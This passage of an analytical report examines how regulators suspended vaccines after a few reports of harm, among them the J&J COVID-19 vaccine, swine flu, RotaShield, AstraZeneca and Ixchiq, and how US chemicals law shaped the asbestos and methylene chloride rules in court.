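Onakpoya and colleagues suggest that regulators who learn of a death could suspend the drug while they ask other agencies for their reports. Doing this after every reported death would interrupt many useful treatments, because seriously ill people often die while taking medicines that did them no harm. Suspension is more reasonable when several unexplained deaths occur and patients have a good alternative. It also need not be permanent. The makers of natalizumab, a multiple sclerosis drug, stopped selling it in 2005 after a rare brain infection killed patients. It returned in 2006 with compulsory registration and monitoring,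 because for some patients the benefit was worth the risk.

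## Suspending a vaccine on a few cases

Regulators have sometimes acted within weeks of the first report of harm from a vaccine, while many unsafe drugs have stayed on sale for years after such a report. On 13 April 2021, American health agencies recommended halting use of Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine 25 days after the first report of a rare clotting disorder, when they had six cases on file.

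Schuchat and Marks (2021), in *Joint CDC and FDA Statement on Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 Vaccine*, announced the pause on behalf of the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. People in the US had received more than 6.8 million doses. The six patients were women aged 18 to 48 with cerebral venous sinus thrombosis (CVST), a clot in the veins that drain the brain. They also had very few platelets, which was striking because platelets are the blood cells that help blood to clot. One of the women died.

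### How many cases chance would produce

Some people develop CVST without any vaccine, and in a mass campaign a few of them will fall ill soon after an injection by coincidence. An observed-to-expected analysis estimates how many:

expected cases = background rate × people vaccinated × risk window in years

A ratio of reported to expected cases well above 1 suggests that coincidence alone does not explain the reports.

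Shimabukuro (2021), in *Reports of cerebral venous sinus thrombosis with thrombocytopenia after Janssen COVID-19 vaccine*, presented CDC's calculation for women aged 20 to 50, who had received 1,402,712 doses. Vaccination had been going on for 41 days. A woman vaccinated on the first day had 41 days in which to fall ill, and one vaccinated on the last day had almost none, so CDC used half of 41 days, or 5.6 per cent of a year. With a background rate of 1 case per 100,000 people a year, the result is:

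0.00001 × 1,402,712 × 0.056 = 0.79 expected cases

Six reported cases are 7.6 times that number. The background rate is uncertain, so CDC tried several:

| Background rate (per 100,000 a year) | Expected cases | Reported ÷ expected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 15.2 |
| 1.0 | 0.79 | 7.6 |
| 1.5 | 1.18 | 5.1 |
| 2.0 | 1.58 | 3.8 |

Even at the highest rate, chance would produce six or more cases only about 0.6 per cent of the time.

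The evidence was weaker than that figure suggests. The youngest patient was 18, so at least one of the six was outside the age group whose doses CDC had counted. Without her, the ratios range from 3.2 to 12.7. A bigger problem is that the analysis focused on young women because they were the ones who had fallen ill. The same method applied to all 6.86 million doses gives between 1.9 and 7.7 expected cases, so six might not be an excess. CDC described its analysis as "relatively crude", according to Healio's *CDC advisory group says it needs more info on J&J vaccine* (2021).

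The low platelet counts were more convincing than the ratio. The background rates cover every kind of CVST, which doesn't usually involve low platelets. CDC had no reports of CVST with low platelets after 182 million US doses of the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines. At J&J's reporting rate, there would have been about 160. All five women tested also had an antibody associated with a rare reaction to heparin, a common anti-clotting drug. European doctors had just described very similar cases after AstraZeneca's vaccine, which, like J&J's, uses a modified adenovirus.

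### The ten-day pause

Experts advising CDC met every day from 12 to 14 April, according to CDC (2021). The last meeting was of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), which recommends how Americans should use vaccines. ACIP left the pause in place while it waited for more data.

By the time the advisory committee met again on 23 April, CDC had confirmed 15 cases among 7.98 million doses. *Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices* (MacNeil, Su and colleagues, 2021) records a vote of 10 to 4 to resume vaccinating all adults, with a new warning about clots. The four dissenters wanted stronger language about the risk to women under 50.

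Oliver, Wallace and colleagues (2022), in *Use of the Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) COVID-19 Vaccine*, later concluded that the evidence supports a causal link. They count 54 cases, including eight deaths, among 14.1 million doses by the end of August 2021, or 3.8 cases per million. Thirty-nine of the 54 patients had received the vaccine before the pause, although only six cases were known on 13 April. The early cases were also a poor guide to who was at risk. Women aged 18 to 49 made up 13 of the first 15 patients but only 26 of the 54.

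One purpose of the pause was to warn doctors against treating these clots with heparin, which may make them worse. Four of the first six patients had received it. Five of the 39 patients vaccinated before the pause died, as did three of the 15 vaccinated afterwards, so the death rate shows no clear benefit from the warning. Oliver and colleagues suggest that the worst clots progressed too quickly for treatment to help, but there were too few patients to show whether the warning saved anyone.

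In December 2021 ACIP voted unanimously to prefer the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines over J&J's. It still considered J&J's vaccine better than none for every adult age group, but supplies of the other two were now ample, so the relevant comparison was with them. The last American doses of J&J's vaccine expired in May 2023.

### Four other suspensions

| Vaccine | First warning | Recognised signal | Decision | Restriction in force | End of exposure |
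|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swine flu, US | Late November 1976 | December 1976 | 16 December 1976 | At once | December 1976 |
| RotaShield, US | Before August 1998, in trials | August 1998, on the label | July 1999 | At once | July 1999 |
| AstraZeneca, Denmark | Early March 2021 | March 2021 | 11 March 2021 | At once | March 2021 |
| J&J, US | 19 March 2021 | 12 April 2021 | 13 April 2021 | At once | April 2021 for ten days, then May 2023 |
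| Ixchiq, US | Early 2025 | April 2025 | 9 May 2025 for people aged 60 and over, 22 August for everyone | At once | August 2025 |

The last column gives the date when injections stopped. People vaccinated shortly before that date remained at risk for some weeks, because a vaccine cannot be removed from the body.

In early 1976, recruits at an army base in New Jersey caught a swine flu virus similar to the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and the federal government set out to vaccinate the whole country. The programme reached 45 million people in ten weeks, according to *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* by Sencer and Millar (2006), two of the officials who ran it. The first report of Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves and can cause paralysis, came from Minnesota in the third week of November, according to a book by the journalist Laurie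 Garrett quoted in *Guillain-Barré syndrome outbreak, some blamed on swine flu vaccine*.

Guillain-Barré syndrome affects about 1 or 2 people in 100,000 each year, so 45 million unvaccinated people would have about 50 to 100 cases in any six weeks. Epidemiologists argued over whether vaccinated people had more cases than that, and whether any excess appeared only because doctors were looking harder for the syndrome. Most decided that the excess was real, and officials stopped the programme on 16 December.

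The officials who suspended the 1976 swine flu vaccine were right that there were more cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome than expected among vaccinated people. *Risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome after 2010–2011 influenza vaccination* cites a relative risk of 7.6 and about ten extra cases per million vaccinations, which would be about 450 extra cases among the 45 million people vaccinated. The Institute of Medicine's Immunization Safety Review committee later concluded that the evidence favoured a causal link in adults.

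People lost little protection against swine flu when vaccination stopped, because the virus never spread. Sencer and Millar argue that in a real epidemic the vaccine's benefit would have outweighed its risk. But the suspension also covered the vaccine against the ordinary flu strain then circulating, and people at high risk had to wait until February 1977 for it. The new health secretary announced its return and dismissed Sencer, then the CDC's director, at the same time.

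Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea in young children. During trials of RotaShield, the first licensed vaccine against it, a few babies had intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into the next and blocks it. The condition was more common among vaccinated babies than in the comparison group, but the difference was not statistically significant. According to *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception*, the manufacturer listed the condition on the label, and the operators of the national reporting system created a search term for it. *The dichotomy of pathogens and allergens in vaccination approaches* states that RotaShield was approved on 31 August 1998, that 15 cases had been reported by 7 July 1999, and that the vaccine was withdrawn on 15 October. In mid-July, the CDC had recommended suspending its use.

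A simple observed-to-expected ratio would not have justified that suspension. In its July 1999 notice, CDC estimated that chance alone would produce 14 to 16 cases in the week after vaccination, about as many as the reporting system had received in total. CDC acted because such systems miss many cases and because early results from two other sources also pointed to a risk. When reporting is incomplete, a ratio near 1 is therefore weak evidence that a vaccine is safe.

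A national case-control study then confirmed the harm by comparing babies who had the blockage with similar babies who did not. *Intussusception in children under five years of age in Enugu, Nigeria* puts the risk at about one case per 10,000 vaccinated babies and says that the withdrawal delayed efforts against rotavirus worldwide. Two successor vaccines arrived in 2006, each after a safety trial of more than 60,000 babies. They cause one or two extra cases per 100,000, according to *Childhood Intussusception*, and health authorities have kept them in use.

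The delay mattered most in poor countries. *Intussusception among infants in Tanzania* puts deaths from rotavirus at about 400,000 children a year worldwide. With roughly 130 million births a year, that is about 3,000 deaths per million children. For every million children, a vaccine that prevented half of those deaths would save 1,500 lives and cause about 100 bowel blockages, many of them treatable. In the United States, rotavirus killed perhaps 5 to 15 children per million, so 100 blockages were a much larger harm relative to the benefit. The decision was defensible for American babies but probably wrong for many others. It is unclear how many more children died as a result, because the manufacturer might not have supplied poor countries quickly or cheaply.

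Denmark suspended AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine on 11 March 2021, after reports of blood clots there and in Austria. Germany, France, Italy and Spain followed on 15 March, while Britain and Belgium kept using it. On 18 March the European Medicines Agency said that the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks, and most countries resumed within days. Many then limited the vaccine to older people, with minimum ages that included 55 in France, 60 in Germany and 65 in Sweden. Denmark dropped it from its vaccination programme in April.

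The EMA accepted a possible link on 7 April. That month Europe was reporting about 10 cases per million vaccinated adults (Oliver, 2021). Some of the disagreement between countries was reasonable. Norway had little COVID-19 at the time and found five severe cases among about 130,000 people, many of whom were health workers young enough to be at higher risk. Britain had vaccinated its oldest people first and had just been through a deadly winter. But national differences don't explain why neighbouring countries with similar epidemics chose age limits that differed by ten years.

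The French company Valneva makes Ixchiq, a vaccine against chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and joint pain. The vaccine contains a weakened live virus, which can cause a similar illness. By early May 2025 regulators knew of 17 serious cases, two of them fatal, in people aged 62 to 89, out of about 80,000 doses distributed worldwide. That is more than 200 per million doses, compared with fewer than four per million for the blood clots linked to Johnson & Johnson's Covid-19 vaccine. American agencies recommended a pause for people aged 60 and over on 9 May, lifted it with new warnings on 6 August, and suspended the licence on 22 August after further cases abroad. The FDA attributed one death from inflammation of the brain directly to the vaccine.

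The vaccine has not returned to the American market. Smirnova and Marchandon report in *Valneva chute après le retrait de ses demandes d’autorisation pour Ixchiq* that in January 2026 the FDA also put further clinical trials on hold because of a serious illness in a younger adult abroad, and that Valneva withdrew its US applications. Britain licensed Ixchiq in February 2025 (Marshall, 2026, *Chikungunya vaccine withdrawn after safety review*). Valneva (2026) announced on 7 October 2026 that the British regulator, the MHRA, had revoked the licence. It said the decision rested on known safety data and that the vaccine remained authorised in the European Union, Canada and Brazil.

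The MHRA published its advice to doctors 13 days later. MHRA's *IXCHIQ Chikungunya vaccine* (2026) says that most serious reactions occurred in older or already ill people, but some patients had no known health conditions. It points travellers to other vaccines and to mosquito nets and repellent. The British revocation did travellers little harm, since Valneva had not actively distributed Ixchiq in Britain for months because of poor sales. A revocation during an outbreak would do more harm.

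### Did the pauses put people off vaccines?

MacNeil and colleagues cite surveys in which the share of American adults willing to take J&J's vaccine fell from 49 per cent before the pause to 19 per cent on 19 April. The evidence on willingness to get vaccinated in general was mixed. In one poll, 40 per cent of people said they were more likely to get vaccinated than a month earlier, while in another survey about half of the unvaccinated said the pause had made them less likely to get vaccinated.

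*Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome* used two large online surveys from before, during and after the pause. The share of unvaccinated people who were hesitant was rising before the pause and levelled off afterwards. The study concluded that the pause was unlikely to be a major barrier to vaccination. The earlier rise is hard to interpret because willing people left the unvaccinated group once vaccinated. Two-thirds of respondents had heard of the pause, but only 44 per cent of those could name blood clots as the reason without prompting. Mishra and Dexter (2024), in *Response of Unvaccinated US Adults to Official Information About the Pause*, also found gaps in public understanding of CDC's messages.

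Europe is a better comparison because some countries paused AstraZeneca's vaccine and others did not. *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe* compared the change in uptake between the two groups and found no significant difference for COVID-19 vaccines overall, although people moved away from AstraZeneca's. This is good evidence against a large loss of confidence in the countries that paused. It can't rule out a loss across the whole continent, since people everywhere saw the same news. Vaccines were also scarce that spring, so the uptake figures may hide some refusals, because someone else would usually have taken the refused dose.

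### What ten days without a vaccine cost

When the agencies announced the J&J pause, Amesh Adalja, an infectious disease doctor at Johns Hopkins, told Healio that he feared a wave of cancellations for a vaccine whose benefits strongly outweighed its risks. COVID-19 was killing hundreds of Americans a day, so withholding a vaccine also harmed people, although nobody could identify them.

CDC's model gives a rough estimate of how many deaths the vaccine could prevent. MacNeil and colleagues report that if vaccination resumed at half its earlier pace, it would prevent 586 to 1,435 deaths in six months, depending on how fast the virus spread, and cause 26 cases of the clotting disorder. The model assumed 9.8 million doses, so each million would prevent about 60 to 146 deaths.

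At the earlier pace, Americans would have received about 1.1 million doses in ten days. If everyone who missed a dose had stayed unvaccinated for six months, the pause would have caused roughly 60 to 160 deaths. If they had all received a vaccine ten days late, it would have caused perhaps four to nine. At the rates CDC later measured, 1.1 million doses would have caused about four cases of the clotting disorder and less than one death. In hindsight, the pause probably caused more deaths than it prevented by avoiding clots.

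Officials did not have those rates on 13 April. Symptoms typically began about eight days after the injection, and many people had received theirs only recently, so many more cases might have followed the six already reported. The pause also gave CDC time to find more cases and tell doctors how to treat them. The best argument against the pause is that CDC could have sent doctors the same warning without stopping vaccination.

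A narrower restriction, resuming vaccination only for people aged 50 and over, was also possible. In CDC's model, a million doses given to women aged 18 to 49 would directly prevent six deaths from COVID-19 and cause seven clotting cases, of which one or two would be fatal at the death rate known in April. The same number of doses given to women aged 50 and over would directly prevent 394 deaths and cause one clotting case. Yet resuming only for people aged 50 and over would have prevented 54 to 257 deaths, far fewer than resuming for all adults, because vaccinating younger people also protects others from infection. Resuming for all adults meant that young women would carry most of the clotting risk for a benefit that went largely to other people. ACIP kept the vaccine available to all adults, partly because a single dose suited homeless people and others who might not return for a second.

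### Why regulators could act in days

Even a few cases of an unusual illness stand out. If J&J's vaccine had caused six heart attacks instead of six rare clots, nobody would have noticed, because roughly 1,000 recipients would have had heart attacks in the same period anyway. Rofecoxib's effect on the heart stayed in dispute for years partly because heart attacks are common.

Officials also knew how many people had received each vaccine, and when. Clinics reported the doses they gave, and J&J's vaccine was a single dose, so within days CDC could calculate how many cases to expect. CDC's own network of linked health records included only about 113,000 J&J recipients and no cases, so it was too small to help.

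Stopping was administratively simple. The federal government had bought the COVID-19 vaccines, and state programmes and pharmacies followed CDC's advice, so a recommendation worked almost like an order. The chronology in *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) describes a similar plan for the 1976 programme, in which the federal government bought the vaccine and the states distributed it. To stop the use of an ordinary drug, a regulator may have to persuade the manufacturer and thousands of doctors.

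Vaccine recipients are usually healthy, so a sudden severe illness is harder to blame on an existing condition, and people and officials will accept less risk. A patient who stops taking a medicine may get worse within days, but most people who wait an extra ten days for a vaccine come to no harm. Suspension was also easier in 2021 because Americans could take Pfizer's or Moderna's vaccine instead, and in 1976 because there was no epidemic to protect against.

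Finally, regulators could call these decisions temporary, so they needed less evidence than for a permanent ban. Yet use of the J&J vaccine never returned to its earlier pace. Americans received about 8 million doses in the first seven weeks and 6 million in the four months after the pause. Demand for all COVID-19 vaccines was also falling during those months, however, and contamination at a factory had reduced J&J's supply.

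## Proving the case in court: US chemicals law and the asbestos ban

Officials needed little proof to pause a vaccine, but a permanent ban on a commercial product has to survive lawsuits from the companies that sell it. In 1991 a US appeals court threw out most of the EPA's ban on asbestos, although the judges accepted that asbestos is toxic.

### Old chemicals and new ones

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 covers most chemicals, but not those regulated under other laws, such as pesticides and medicines. About 62,000 chemicals were already in use when EPA compiled its first inventory, and the Act let them stay on the market. To restrict one, EPA had to show that it presented an "unreasonable risk" to health or the environment.

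A company with a new chemical had to notify EPA 90 days before making it. EPA could extend the review by another 90 days, but production could begin if EPA took no action before the review ended. The company had to hand over any test results it had, but did not have to run tests. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2005 that only about 15 per cent of notices contained health or safety data.

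EPA also had trouble getting tests done on older chemicals. To require a test, it first had to find that the existing data were insufficient and that the chemical "may present" an unreasonable risk. This route is still in the Act, as the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit (2024) explained. EPA therefore needed some evidence of risk, though less than proof, before it could order tests to learn more about that risk. Instead of showing risk, it could show that companies made the chemical in large amounts and that many people were exposed to it. Either way, EPA had to write a new regulation each time, which took between two and ten years according to GAO. By 2005 it had required tests for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals.

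Researchers had studied asbestos for decades, so the case shows what happens when a regulator already has plenty of evidence of harm.

### Ten years of preparation

Asbestos is a mineral fibre that resists fire and most solvents. Manufacturers put it in insulation, cement, roofing, water pipes and car brakes. People who inhale the dust can develop lung cancer, asbestosis (scarring of the lungs) or mesothelioma (cancer of the lining of the lungs or abdomen), usually decades later.

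EPA announced in October 1979 that it intended to use the Act against asbestos. A panel reviewed more than 100 studies, and in 1986 EPA concluded that asbestos could cause cancer at any level of exposure and posed an unreasonable risk. In July 1989 EPA issued a rule banning the manufacture, import, processing and sale of most asbestos products. A law-school case comment, *A "Hard Look" at a Soft Analysis*, notes that the rule came at least sixty years after the first published reports of asbestos disease.

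The ban was to take effect in three stages: flooring, roofing felt and clothing in August 1990, most brakes in 1993, and pipes, shingles and the remaining products in 1996. EPA estimated that the whole rule would cost $450 million to $800 million and prevent 202 deaths, or 148 if it discounted future deaths.

### What the judges wanted EPA to show

Asbestos companies challenged the rule in the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. A panel of three judges overturned most of it on 18 October 1991 in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*. Judge Smith (1991) wrote the panel's opinion.

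Courts usually uphold a federal regulation unless it is "arbitrary and capricious". This Act set a stricter test, requiring EPA to have "substantial evidence" in the record it had compiled. Substantial evidence is evidence that a reasonable person might accept as adequate after considering any contrary evidence in the record. It is a lower standard than proof on the balance of probabilities.

Besides evidence of the danger, EPA needed evidence about the alternatives to a ban. The Act required it to protect people adequately "using the least burdensome requirements". The options it listed included a complete ban, a limit on quantities, a ban on particular uses, and warning labels. Smith interpreted this to mean that EPA had to start with the mildest option and work out the costs and benefits of each one, and could ban a product only if nothing milder would reduce the risk to an acceptable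 level.

EPA had compared just two situations, one with no further regulation under the Act and one with no asbestos. It had considered five versions of the ban, but they differed only in their dates. It had not calculated how many lives stricter workplace controls would save, because it believed no level of exposure was free of risk. Smith replied that Congress had not asked EPA to reduce the risk to zero.

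EPA had also refused to assess the dangers of asbestos substitutes. Water companies would probably switch to PVC or iron pipes, and EPA conceded that making PVC pipe might carry a cancer risk similar to that of making asbestos pipe. For brakes, a study that EPA had commissioned from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers found that the substitutes might not be safe enough, especially in older cars designed for asbestos brakes. Fatal crashes could therefore offset the cancers that a ban prevented. EPA had to respond once somebody produced credible evidence that a likely substitute was dangerous, though it did not have to investigate every possible one.

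EPA had argued that where no substitute existed, the ban would encourage companies to invent one, and that companies that failed could apply for an exemption. Smith rejected this because companies would have had to prove they deserved the exemption, and EPA could not reduce its own burden of proof by shifting part of it to them after the ban.

Finally, EPA had changed its method too late for the companies to question the new estimates. After the public hearings closed, it estimated workers' exposure in some jobs from measurements taken in similar jobs. In one version of the calculation, this raised the estimated number of deaths avoided from 120 to 168. For certain gaskets, the new estimates accounted for almost 80 per cent of the benefits.

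### The cost of saving a life

Smith used EPA's own figures to show how expensive some parts of the ban would be:

| Product | Deaths avoided over 13 years | Cost ($ million) | Cost per death avoided ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shingles | 0.32 | 23–34 | 72–106 |
| Pipe | 3 | 128–227 | 43–76 |
| Coatings | 3.33 | 46–181 | 14–54 |
| Paper products | 0.60 | 4–5 | 7–8 |
| Gaskets | 32 | 207–263 | 6–8 |

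Brakes and similar parts, which are not in this table, accounted for more than 100 of the 148 discounted deaths avoided, at a relatively low cost. The cost of the whole rule works out at only $3 million to $5 million per death avoided, but EPA had to justify banning each product separately, so the benefits of banning asbestos brakes could not count toward the case for banning asbestos pipes.

The judges also thought EPA's method of discounting future deaths made these figures too favourable to the agency. Discounting gives a future cost or benefit less weight than an immediate one. At 3 per cent a year, a death avoided in 30 years counts as 1/1.03³⁰, or about 0.41, of a death avoided today. Smith accepted discounting lives as well as money, since discounting only money would shrink the costs but not the benefits. But he objected that EPA had discounted deaths from the date of exposure instead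 of the date of injury. If the cancer appears 30 years after exposure, correcting this raises a cost of $10 million per death avoided to about $24 million.

EPA had counted only 13 years of benefits, up to 2000, and called any later lives saved "unquantified benefits". Smith found this far too short, because a 20-year-old starting work would remain at risk for more than 30 years after the period ended. He was right that EPA could not justify any cost, however high, by pointing to benefits it had chosen not to measure. But he then used the cost per life saved over the same short period as evidence that the ban was unreasonable. Counting more years might have lowered that figure, though some of the costs would have continued too.

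### What survived

The judges agreed that EPA could use the Act to deal with a danger that several agencies were responsible for regulating, and they let it treat all types of asbestos as equally dangerous. EPA could also ban products that were no longer made and uses not yet invented.

EPA then asked the court whether the surviving part of the ban covered products that companies had stopped making because of the ban's first stage, which had been in force for more than a year. The court replied in a clarification the following month (*Corrosion Proof Fittings v. Environmental Protection Agency*, Fifth Circuit, 1991) that it covered only products already out of production when EPA issued the rule on 12 July 1989. Companies that had obeyed the ban could therefore resume production. The remaining ban covered flooring felt, four kinds of asbestos paper, and any new uses.

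### A weak record or an impossible standard?

Within a week of the judgment, environmentalists were saying that it proved the Act inadequate, according to a news report that Nakayama (1992) cites. But the opinion gives some support to a milder reading, that EPA had prepared its case badly and could have repaired it. The judges sent the rule back for EPA to try again. They said they would have been tempted to uphold the brake ban if the companies had disputed only EPA's figures, and that they might have accepted a ban on asbestos brakes in new cars if EPA had first considered less restrictive options. Carmakers were already switching away from asbestos, and EPA could have returned with a rule limited to brakes in new cars.

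The argument that the court set an impossible standard rests on the amount of work the standard required. For a rule covering ten products, with six milder options for each, EPA might need to make 60 comparisons before it reached the ban, and it would also have to study the substitutes. EPA had already spent ten years on asbestos, which was one of the best understood hazards in the country. Smith said that Congress had not demanded an exhaustive cost-benefit analysis, but it is hard to see how EPA could have satisfied the rest of the opinion without something close to one.

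EPA's later record seems to point to an impossible standard. GAO counted five chemicals or groups of chemicals that EPA had restricted under its powers over existing chemicals between 1976 and 2005:

| Chemical | Main action | Date |
|---|---|---|
| PCBs, used in electrical equipment | Ban ordered by Congress in the Act itself | 1976 |
| Chlorofluorocarbons | Ban on most use in aerosol sprays | 1978 |
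| Dioxin | Limits on disposal of certain wastes at one Arkansas plant | 1980 |
| Asbestos | Ban, mostly overturned in 1991 | 1989 |
| Hexavalent chromium | Ban on use in the cooling towers of air-conditioning systems | 1990 |

All five actions came before the asbestos decision. In the 25 years after it, EPA did not restrict any more existing chemicals under this general power, although Congress sometimes acted itself, as it did for formaldehyde in wood products in 2010. EPA proposed banning small lead fishing weights in 1994 but never finished the rule, so Rothschild (2024) slightly overstates the case in writing that EPA never again sought to prohibit an existing chemical under the Act.

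This record can't settle whether the standard was impossible to meet or EPA's managers only believed it was, because EPA would have behaved the same way in either case and never brought a better-prepared asbestos rule back to court. The government also did not appeal to the Supreme Court. Elliott, a former EPA general counsel, called the failure a "disaster" in an interview held by the Science History Institute, and mainly blamed a conservative interpretation of the law. In his view, rewording the Act would not be enough if judges kept reading it narrowly.

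EPA could probably have repaired the brake ban but not the whole rule, at least not with the resources it was willing to commit. It had tried to remove almost every use of asbestos at once, including some where EPA itself estimated that a ban would prevent less than one death. A narrower rule would have prevented most of the deaths and required far less evidence.

American asbestos use fell anyway, from about 803,000 tonnes in 1973 to about 1,700 in 2007. Stricter workplace limits helped, and lawsuits probably did too, because companies that might have defeated a ban still had to pay people who fell ill. *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* (Gelman, 2026) traces the modern era of asbestos litigation to the same Fifth Circuit's 1973 decision in a case brought by an insulation worker.

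### The 2016 reform

Congress amended the Act in June 2016 through the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act. EPA must now decide, without considering cost, whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk. If it does, EPA must restrict it enough to remove that risk. EPA still considers cost when choosing the restriction, but the Act no longer requires it to choose the "least burdensome" one.

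EPA can also order tests directly when it needs them for a risk evaluation, without writing a regulation or first finding that the chemical may be dangerous. A company can no longer go ahead with a new chemical just because EPA has not objected. The Fifth Circuit (2024) explained that EPA must find that the chemical presents an unreasonable risk, that it is not likely to, or that the evidence is insufficient. If the evidence is insufficient, EPA must restrict the chemical or require further testing.

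The reform also added deadlines. A risk evaluation should take three years, or three and a half with an extension. If EPA finds an unreasonable risk, it has two years to issue a final rule, and can extend that by up to two more years.

EPA missed most of these deadlines. It began its first ten evaluations in December 2016. It finished one on time, for the solvent methylene chloride, and the other nine late, by January 2021. It finished none of the next 20 by their extended deadline in 2023. By the end of 2024, it had issued final rules for five of the first ten chemicals.

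Even so, the reform sped up restrictions. Between 2016 and the end of 2024, EPA restricted ten existing chemicals, twice the number of chemicals or groups that GAO counted for the Act's first three decades. Congress had told EPA to handle five of the ten by a quicker route because they persist in the environment and build up in the body. The courts had not yet reviewed most of the new rules.

### The second asbestos ban

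EPA published its risk evaluation for chrysotile, or white asbestos, on 4 January 2021. The Asbestos Disease Awareness Organization (2021), whose court petition gives this date, complained that the evaluation left out some uses and health effects. Chrysotile was the only type of raw asbestos known to still be entering the United States. EPA banned its remaining uses on 28 March 2024, about 15 months after the basic two-year deadline.

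The new ban was much narrower than the old one. According to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, it covered filters used in making chlorine, sheet gaskets in chemical plants, and some brakes and other friction parts. Some chlorine plants have up to 12 years to change their equipment. Chemical companies sued because they thought the rule went too far. A steelworkers' union objected that the rule protected workers in titanium dioxide plants during the phase-out but not those in other chemical plants. Public health groups wanted it to cover more types and uses of asbestos.

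In February 2025 the court paused the lawsuit so that EPA's leaders under the new administration could review the rule, but the ban stayed in effect. In June those leaders said they would rewrite the rule, which could have taken two and a half years, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Backs Off Plan to Revamp Chrysotile Asbestos Phase Out Rule* (2025). EPA abandoned the plan on 7 July. The Washington Examiner's *Trump administration backs off asbestos rule repeal* quotes the agency's statement that it would explore guidance for companies instead.

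By September 2025 the chemical companies were arguing that EPA had restricted more than "necessary" to address the risk and should have left some matters to other agencies, as Inside EPA's *Seeing High TSCA Bar, Industry Renews Call For Asbestos Rule Vacatur* (2025) reported. The following May they dropped one of their three claims because companies were already complying with the requirement it challenged, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chemical Industry Coalition Drops One Claim in Asbestos Lawsuit* (2026). A long lawsuit can help a regulator if the rule stays in force, because companies that have already paid to comply have less to gain from winning.

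The court instead decided the case on whether the parties had the right to sue. *EPA defends Biden-era asbestos ban in court* (Borst, 2026) reports that the judges asked only about this at the hearing on 1 June 2026. EPA had not originally raised the question. On 19 November, in *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, Judge Engelhardt (2026) dismissed every challenge because no party had properly shown that the rule harmed it or its members. The chemical associations' opening brief had barely discussed their right to sue and identified no affected member.

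Gelman describes the rule as the first asbestos ban under the Act to outlast an appeal. The dates are slow by any standard:

| Date | Asbestos in the United States |
|---|---|
| First warning | 1920s or earlier: published reports of disease |
| Recognised signal | October 1979: EPA's notice (workplace limits date from 1971) |
| Decision | July 1989, mostly overturned in 1991; March 2024 for chrysotile |
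| Restriction in force | First stage August 1990, lost in 1991; second ban in stages from 2024 |
| End of exposure | Probably decades away, because older buildings still contain asbestos |

The ban survived without any court deciding that EPA had proved its case, so its survival is not evidence that the 2016 reform made the legal standard easier to meet.

### Methylene chloride: the reform's first real test

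The Fifth Circuit did reach that question for methylene chloride, which companies use as a solvent and paint stripper. The fumes can kill, and the solvent may also cause cancer. In 2019 EPA banned it in paint strippers sold to consumers, and another appeals court, the Second Circuit, rejected challenges to that narrow rule. In 2024 EPA phased out all but 13 uses of the solvent and set strict exposure limits for those that remained.

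On 15 September 2026, in *East Fork Enterprises v. EPA*, three Fifth Circuit judges unanimously overturned the 2024 methylene chloride rule and the finding of risk behind it. EPA had judged the risk of the chemical as a whole, but the court held that the Act required it to judge each use. EPA had also assumed that workers did not wear protective equipment properly. Its limit for short exposures was 16 parts per million, compared with the existing workplace limit of 125. EPA relied on one study of 12 people for the lower limit, according to Mondaq's *Fifth Circuit Vacates EPA’s TSCA Risk Management Rule For Methylene Chloride*.

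Chemical Processing's *EPA's Methylene Chloride Ruling Overturned* reports that the American Chemistry Council, an industry group, welcomed the court's decision as a return to evidence about real working conditions, while the campaign group Toxic-Free Future said it put people at risk of cancer and death. The National Law Review's *TSCA Upheaval* suggests that the decision could disrupt EPA's work as much as the 1991 judgment did.

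The 2016 reform removed only some of the obstacles EPA faced in 1991. Congress dropped the "least burdensome" test but kept "substantial evidence" and "unreasonable risk", and the court relied on both. But EPA had a better record available from its 2020 evaluation, in which it examined 53 uses one by one and found an unreasonable risk in 47, even assuming that workers wore protective equipment. EPA discarded that finding in 2021 and made a new one for the whole chemical. A rule based on the 2020 finding would have avoided two of the court's main objections, though perhaps not its criticism of the exposure limits.

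EPA has also tried and failed to avoid this part of the Act. In 2023 it used its powers over new uses to order the company Inhance to stop a process that created PFAS, a group of very persistent chemicals. Inhance had used the process since 1983. The Fifth Circuit overturned the orders in March 2024 because a 40-year-old process is not a new use, according to Mondaq's *EPA Exceeds Statutory Authority In PFAS Fluorination Case*. EPA would have to use its powers over existing chemicals and consider the costs.

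### The legal standard as a second threshold

Under NTIA's programme, the government compares an indicator with a threshold and then considers whether to act. EPA had completed the equivalent steps for asbestos by 1986, with more than 100 studies and a formal finding of unreasonable risk. The ban still failed because the legal standard was a second threshold, and much of the evidence needed to meet it was of a different kind.

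Studies of sick workers can establish that asbestos causes cancer, but justifying a ban also takes evidence that those studies can't provide, such as how many lives better ventilation would save, whether replacement brakes stop a car in time, and what iron pipes cost. A regulator who monitors only harm will have to start collecting that evidence after deciding to act, while the product stays on sale. EPA could have studied brake substitutes at any time after 1979.

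The second threshold also rises with the severity of the restriction. Smith wrote that EPA bore a heavier burden for a ban than for milder regulation. Under a different law, the federal workplace safety agency, OSHA, cut the legal limit for asbestos in the air from 12 fibres per cubic centimetre to 0.2 between 1971 and 1991. A regulator who expects a lawsuit may therefore protect people sooner by first setting a limit or restricting the most dangerous use than by preparing a complete ban.

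Regulators also find it hard to know in advance where the second threshold lies. In *East Fork*, the court treated "unreasonable risk" as a legal standard for judges to interpret, and decided that the Act did not authorise a precautionary approach. EPA had finished its methylene chloride rule more than two years before that decision.

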